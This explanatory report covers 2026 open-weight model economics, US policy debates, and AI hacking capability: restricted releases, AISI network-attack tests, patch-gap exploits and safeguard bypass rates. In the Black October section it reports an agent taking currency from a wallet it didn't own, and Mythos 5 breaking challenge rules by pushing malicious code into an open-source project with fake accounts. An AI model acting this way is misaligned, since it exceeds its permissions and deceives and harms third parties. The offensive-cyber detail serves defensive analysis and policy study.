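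A company that waits three months to release a model loses three months of sales, and its closest rival may release something better in the meantime. But if the model can speed up the company's own research, the company gets much of the benefit without selling access.

### Alibaba closes its best model

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights, so developers can use it only through Alibaba's own services. Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first of Alibaba's Max models with open weights, according to the Korean forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan's contrast between Qwen4-Max and earlier Qwen flagships therefore makes the change sound larger than it was. Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

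A company that publishes a model's weights gains users and free improvements, but it also lets other companies sell the same model. Once the model is good enough for people to pay for, that competition matters more than the gains. Alibaba has good reason to want sales from Qwen4-Max, which it says completes an average task in its internal office test for $1.67, down from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max.

A developer can also keep publishing weights but restrict how large customers use them. The chairs' foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), notes that some new licences require big commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The chairs see these moves as part of a plan by Chinese companies to make their models cheap and widespread, then charge the customers who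 depend on them.

The chairs compare AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies kept buying despite warnings in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs argue that AI models could be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products.

The chairs' own evidence only partly supports this fear. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A new licence also cannot disable a copy that a firm already has. A firm would become dependent mainly if it needed the next version and no other developer offered one as good. Lambert sees more inertia than DoorDash does. He says firms often set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it.

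The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also examined whether American firms had a real alternative to expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and the chairs concluded that they didn't. In the ranking they used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Eleven days after the report, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scored about the same as Fable 5. This weakens the chairs' conclusion somewhat, although a high score doesn't make a model cheap to run or widely used.

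### The American debate over restrictions

In April 2026, the White House promised to help American developers detect Chinese companies that copied their models by using the models' answers without permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Kimi K3 then shifted the debate from copying to the Chinese models themselves. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

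The companies' positions followed their business interests quite closely. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the Chinese models, had pushed for restrictions on national security grounds. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed the restrictions. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run one. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

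OpenAI took a different position in public. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he avoided opposing a ban outright. The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI later signed it too, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Both accounts of OpenAI may be true, since a company can oppose a general ban and still want limits on its Chinese rivals.

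The administration then backed away from a ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the administration's new arrangement for testing models was voluntary and did not restrict open models after release. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou found that, by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation. The maker of GLM-5.2 was already on that list for other reasons, and firms such as Coinbase used its models anyway.

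Some critics wanted a different kind of rule. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing models from any country onto the American market if they pass safety tests. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, so export controls have to act at other points in the process.

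A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next large model might slip from November into 2027 and that the time between Moonshot's releases could double from six months to a year. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure on these firms from American competitors as well as from the US government.

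In early December 2026, American firms could still download and use Chinese models, but their developers were finding it harder to make new ones. The House chairs wanted to go further and ban these models from all work under federal contracts and from the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their other proposals included a list of the AI models inside each product and an American programme to build open-weight models, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

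### Could a fall in price release the overhang at once?

Competition from open-weight models could keep adoption gradual. If each new ability becomes cheap within months, firms can adopt it in small steps, and little unused ability accumulates. But a sharp fall in price could also make many tasks worth automating in the same month, including some that models could already do long before.

According to Mozilla's figures, the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. K3 went on sale at $15, five weeks after Fable 5 launched at $50. For anyone who considered K3 a good enough substitute, the price fell in one day by as much as it would in about 13 months at that average rate. DeepSeek's price increase in August reversed the equivalent of 9 to 17 months of decline at the same rate.

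Firms also pay employees to check a model's work, so the total cost of a job falls by a smaller percentage than the price of tokens. Suppose an agent needs 200,000 output tokens for a job, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking the result. With Fable 5, the model and the employee cost $10 each. With K3, the model costs $3, which is 70% less, but the total falls by only 35%, from $20 to $13. The saving would be smaller if K3 made more mistakes and checking took longer.

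The number of new uses that become worthwhile when costs fall depends on how much each job is worth. If job values are spread evenly between $1 and $100, a fall in cost from $20 to $13 makes only about 7% more of the jobs worthwhile. If many jobs are worth around $15, the same fall makes all of those worthwhile. Nobody seems to have measured how job values are distributed.

Work that people don't check item by item is more likely to increase suddenly. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries used 1,000 output tokens, the summaries would cost $12,500 a day at Fable 5's price and about $220 at DeepSeek's July price. Few firms would pay $4.6 million a year for summaries that an employee may never read, but many might pay $80,000. Firms that already had software for switching between models could also add this work quickly.

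So far there is more evidence that firms are replacing expensive models than that they are finding many new uses for AI. Gergely cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that AI spending at the top 1% of businesses fell by 10% in August. Those firms may still have used AI more. If they paid half as much per token, they would have used 80% more tokens. Uber's total cost had stayed flat since March, so it would have run about twice as many sessions if the 52% saving covers the same period. Across American firms, the Census Bureau's biweekly survey found that AI use grew faster after May but did not jump around K3's release.

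Better evidence would separate existing customers from new ones. If competition is keeping the overhang small, hosting companies should see existing customers move the same work to cheaper models, and each new model should add a similar amount of use. If a fall in price is instead letting customers use abilities that models already had, total use should rise sharply within weeks, with much of the increase coming from firms or tasks that had used little AI before. Total spending might then rise even as prices fall. The tasks should also be ones that closed models could do months earlier, because otherwise the cause may be a better model rather than a lower price.

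DeepSeek's price rise offers a rare test of how higher prices affect use, because the company charged more for some of its models without improving them. If hosts' records show that whole categories of work disappeared after 16 August, much of that use depended on the lower price. If customers only moved to other cheap models, the records would provide little evidence of what happens when the lowest price changes for everyone.

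Lambert wrote in February, before K3, that open-weight models would most likely stay six to nine months behind, and that their largest effects would be on research and on the spread of AI around the world over decades. This forecast is unusually modest, since he builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and so has a reason to make a bolder one. Mozilla also finds that firms have trouble putting open models to work, but it believes the main problem is poor tools. If that is right, one good hosting product could speed up adoption a great deal.

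The November chip rule and Alibaba's decision could make sudden changes rarer but larger. If the best open-weight models come out once a year instead of every few months, more abilities will stay expensive between releases, and each release will make more of them cheap at once.

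## Hacking capability in 2026, from restricted models to open weights

Hacking is the best-documented case of an ability moving from a private model to a public download. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could take over a simulated company network on its own, and the company let only selected defenders use it. By early November anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well on such tests as the restricted model Anthropic had released in June. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested most of the models in between.

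Hackers are also likely to be among the quickest adopters, so if a jump in AI capability can have noticeable effects within months in any field, it should in hacking.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic declined to sell Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it started a programme to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access to search their own code for flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

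Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

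AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but couldn't say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

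### How big the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at these two skills separately and reached different conclusions about them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploiting flaws, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is three to thirteen months, so there was a jump, but its size is quite uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend.

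The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders a very large budget to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

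In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the programme a fantastic PR move and says it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's evidence partly supports him on finding flaws, but not on exploiting them. It also suggests that Mythos Preview saves defenders a lot of time, an advantage Schneier leaves out. The model raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

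### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

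Volunteers fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these, or 28%, and confirmed the rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the reported flaws had a fix, and complained that Anthropic released too few details for outsiders to judge. Anthropic offers three explanations. Many of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

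Companies that fix their own code could move faster. In three weeks, business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. So the delay came mostly from people, and a model that was better at finding flaws would only have increased the number waiting to be repaired.

### The first open followers

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners. Bloomberg reported this compromise under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

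Open-weight models were still well behind at this point. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 a week later, and CAISI (2026) found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was somewhat better. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together, again using The Last Ones, in the days before Moonshot published the weights.

| Model | Available from | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full successes |
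|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models (closed) | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

On a second test, with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. The strongest closed models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to see what the models could do, so a member of the public would have been able to do much less with them. K3's safeguards didn't interfere with the test.

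An attacker who fails can try again. If K3's true success rate on such a network were 10% and each attempt independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Attempts against a real company wouldn't be independent, because someone might notice the first one.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so many more people can afford to run it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The company also acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights.

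Some evidence supported the argument about defenders. The model-sharing site Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Safeguards against attackers can also block investigators, who often need to ask the same questions.

Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, who had said in July that more models were a good thing, published a warning about open-weight models with this level of hacking skill. Anthropic gave a fuller account six weeks later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which said that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past Claude's. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026)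 describes the two models as near parity at building exploits.

Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains if customers think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But CAISI had already named GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranked it first. The difference in safeguard percentages matters less than it appears to, because people who download GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards.

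### Turning fixes into attacks

Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 against real-world software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before users get the update. During that interval, which security researchers call the *patch gap*, a skilled reader can use the fix to find the flaw.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

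These costs are not a reliable guide to what criminals would pay for similar attacks. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including its preparations. It spent about as much on Chrome and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

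Still, the study shows why the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws matters. When defenders publish a fix, they show attackers where the flaw is. Attackers then have to exploit it, which is the skill at which models improved sharply in April. Project Glasswing made software safer, but every flaw it found also needed a fix, so it gave attackers more published fixes to study.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes visible the day after an update, six days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw. The attack then works on every fully updated browser for four days, and for longer on the computers of people who put off updates. If the attacker needed only one day, the exposure would last five days. Shipping updates every three days would remove it almost entirely. Defenders can also keep a fix private until it is ready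 to ship, though open-source projects don't usually work that way.

### Black October

In the second half of October, security experts began to talk about "Black October". The most serious event was the disclosure of two flaws, both about ten years old, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, writes that researchers found them with the help of AI models, apparently closed ones from OpenAI.

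Attackers began exploiting the flaws soon after they were made public. As of 21 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had seen nobody exploiting them. On 26 October it listed them as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI or, if so, which models. Skilled people have always been able to study a published fix, and a flaw in most of the world's websites would have attracted them anyway.

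The other incidents that month had little in common. In some, hackers used AI tools to attack organisations very quickly. Some came from human error, and in others an AI acted without anyone ordering an attack. OpenAI disclosed that a research agent had taken practically worthless test currency from a wallet it didn't own. During AISI's tests of Mythos 5 in July, the model couldn't solve a challenge within the rules, so it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept the code, but they refused.

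Some early reports were also wrong. Anthropic first told Axios that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, but the state later said Anthropic had confirmed that the model used a public website. Someone counting headlines in late October would have overestimated how much had changed and learned almost nothing about open-weight models, because the known cases mostly involve closed models. Epoch AI's study shows what an open model could do, but not how criminals have used one.

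The strain on defenders is better documented. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, quotes the head of incident response at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said demand had risen by double digits in six weeks and that even its subcontractors were fully booked. Investigations that one consultant used to handle now needed teams of five to twenty people. He was describing demand for his own company's services, but others in the industry gave Sabin similar accounts. At another firm, analysts spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws, many of which didn't work.

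Cheap AI produces those false alarms, but tests of hacking ability don't measure them. An exploit that fails does no damage, but somebody still has to find out that it fails. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit, while defenders had not sped up. Yang thinks this imbalance could be temporary because AI may eventually install fixes automatically. Some of Sabin's interviewees expected the fight to last another 12 to 18 months.

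### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released its next model on 23 October and the weights on 4 November. The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Removing the material therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model.

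This makes sense if hacking skill comes mostly from being good at programming. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to strong coding and reasoning. A developer can leave textbooks on attacking computers out of the training data, but a model that can understand a large program, spot mistakes in it and keep working for hours has most of what it needs for hacking. It would then be difficult to publish an excellent coding model that is bad at hacking. Someone with the weights could presumably also train the model on the missing material.

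On 8 December AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new and better-protected networks and calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Martin (2026) reports the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but didn't finish. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, Zero Energy.

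There were too few attempts to show which model is better. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so "comparably" is accurate but imprecise. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any task, and AISI didn't need to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. If the failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success. As in April, no defenders were watching the networks, and AISI warned that success there didn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

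Closed models had advanced further by then. A week earlier, AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise Zero Energy, although a setup error had given them extra access at the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### The adaptation buffer

The months between a restricted model and a comparable open-weight model are useful only if people use them to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the *adaptation buffer*. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

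Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. The best model in the world gets more expensive to train every year, so a government can watch the frontier by watching a few very large computing centres. But the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. The ability to break into a power company is a fixed level, so keeping it from criminals forever would require controls on more and more people and machines.

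Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. She would rather treat the spread as inevitable and prepare for it. That preparation includes better AI tools for defenders, training for the people who run power and water systems, and plans for recovering from a large attack.

The length of the buffer matters less than how it compares with the time needed for repairs. If the buffer lasts B months and repairs take R months, software stays exposed for

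exposure = R − B

months, or not at all if repairs finish first. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which makes B about five months. If an organisation needs nine months to find and fix its flaws, it is exposed for four. The nine months are an assumption. A browser maker needs far less, and a hospital with old equipment might need years.

The five months also depend on which models one compares.

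| Start of the buffer | End of the buffer | Length in months | Exposure if repairs take nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview, 24 February | GLM-5.3 weights, late August | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM-5.3 weights, late August | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Mythos 5 released, 9 June | K3.1 Pro weights, 4 November | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Anthropic's own engineers had the longest buffer because they could start before anyone outside the company. Glasswing partners could use the model to search their code in April and May, while a small software company could only read about it. Users of Mythos 5 also lost more than two weeks in June, when Anthropic switched the model off because of the American export order.

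The usual disclosure period for flaws takes up much of the remaining time. Under the 90-day convention, only flaws reported to maintainers by 6 August, roughly eight weeks after Mythos 5's release, could go through a full disclosure cycle before K3.1 Pro arrived.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, as Anthropic did, or researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts earlier. Better prediction doesn't require cooperation from Moonshot or Z.ai, but it might not have helped much in 2026. Mythos Preview was so far above the trend that a forecaster extrapolating from the trend would have expected such a model months later.

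Toner also worries that someone might find a way to make already published models much better at hacking. K3.1 Pro is a mild example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more of the later stages of training, so the extra training turned a model that finished one attack in ten in July into one that matched Mythos 5. Few criminals could pay for that much training, but a government could. Toner doesn't claim that her approach will be enough, and she writes that she wouldn't much like our chances if several dangerous abilities arrived within a few years.

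### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In early October, Lambert, who builds open models, argued that the warnings in April had been wrong. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign that it had changed anything. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a step change.

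Others had been far more alarmed. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, and Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Lambert treated such statements as predictions that anyone could now check.

After the PHP flaws and a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, posted on 30 October, that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He gave more credit to those who had described the problem soberly, and noted that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in causing harm. A browser attack like Epoch AI's, for instance, also requires a victim to visit the attacker's page.

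Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. By the end of October, the evidence mostly fit the milder outcome. But GLM-5.3's first month is a poor test of his claim about April, because Mozilla, Cloudflare and many others had spent months repairing their most important software before the model's weights came out. If Mythos Preview had been open, B would have been zero, and the organisation that needs nine months for repairs would have been exposed for all nine. Attackers also need time to turn a new tool into a campaign, and a month may not be enough.

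He has a better case against the most extreme warnings. Many flaws in open-source software were still unfixed in late August, and GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws about as well as the model that had caused the alarm, yet no catastrophe followed in the next two months. That is hard to reconcile with the view that releasing such a model would quickly bring down essential services. It is consistent with Anthropic's warning, which was only that the fallout *could* be severe.

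### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages came right after Black October, and they looked to many people like the disaster that the warnings had described.

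According to an Associated Press report that month, the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. Large computer systems often fail for ordinary reasons, and several will sometimes fail in the same week by chance.

One of the outages, the NSA's, does seem to be connected with AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Installing fixes quickly leaves less time to test them, and a bad fix can stop a system just as an attack can. A jump in hacking ability can therefore lead to outages that affect the public even if every attack fails. The advice to patch faster also has limits, because an organisation that halves its testing time to shorten its exposure may prevent an outage caused by an attack but suffer one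 caused by a bad fix.

### A jump in ability, a faster pace of harm

Closed models' ability to exploit flaws jumped in the spring, after progress had already been speeding up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability doubled about every eight months, and it later revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above both trend lines, but they also completed nearly all the tests, so the size of the jump is hard to measure.

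Open-weight models then made the jump in hacking capability available to everyone else, after roughly their usual lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.2 couldn't finish the attack on The Last Ones, K3 occasionally could, and by November K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on harder networks.

Outside the laboratory, the effects look more like a speeding-up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found at the end of September that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and what kinds they discover. Most of what happened in October had happened before, but with fewer flaws and more time to fix them. The change was still sudden for the people who fix them. The number of serious flaws on record more than tripled within two months of Anthropic's announcement, and in October some of the people fixing them were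 sleeping less and calling in teams of twenty.

Almost everyone else would have noticed little beyond news reports and more frequent updates. The restricted release may partly explain this, because it gave the largest software makers several months to work before open-weight models caught up. Luck or the difficulty of real attacks could also explain it. Since nobody published a Mythos-class model in April, the events of 2026 don't show how much each factor mattered.
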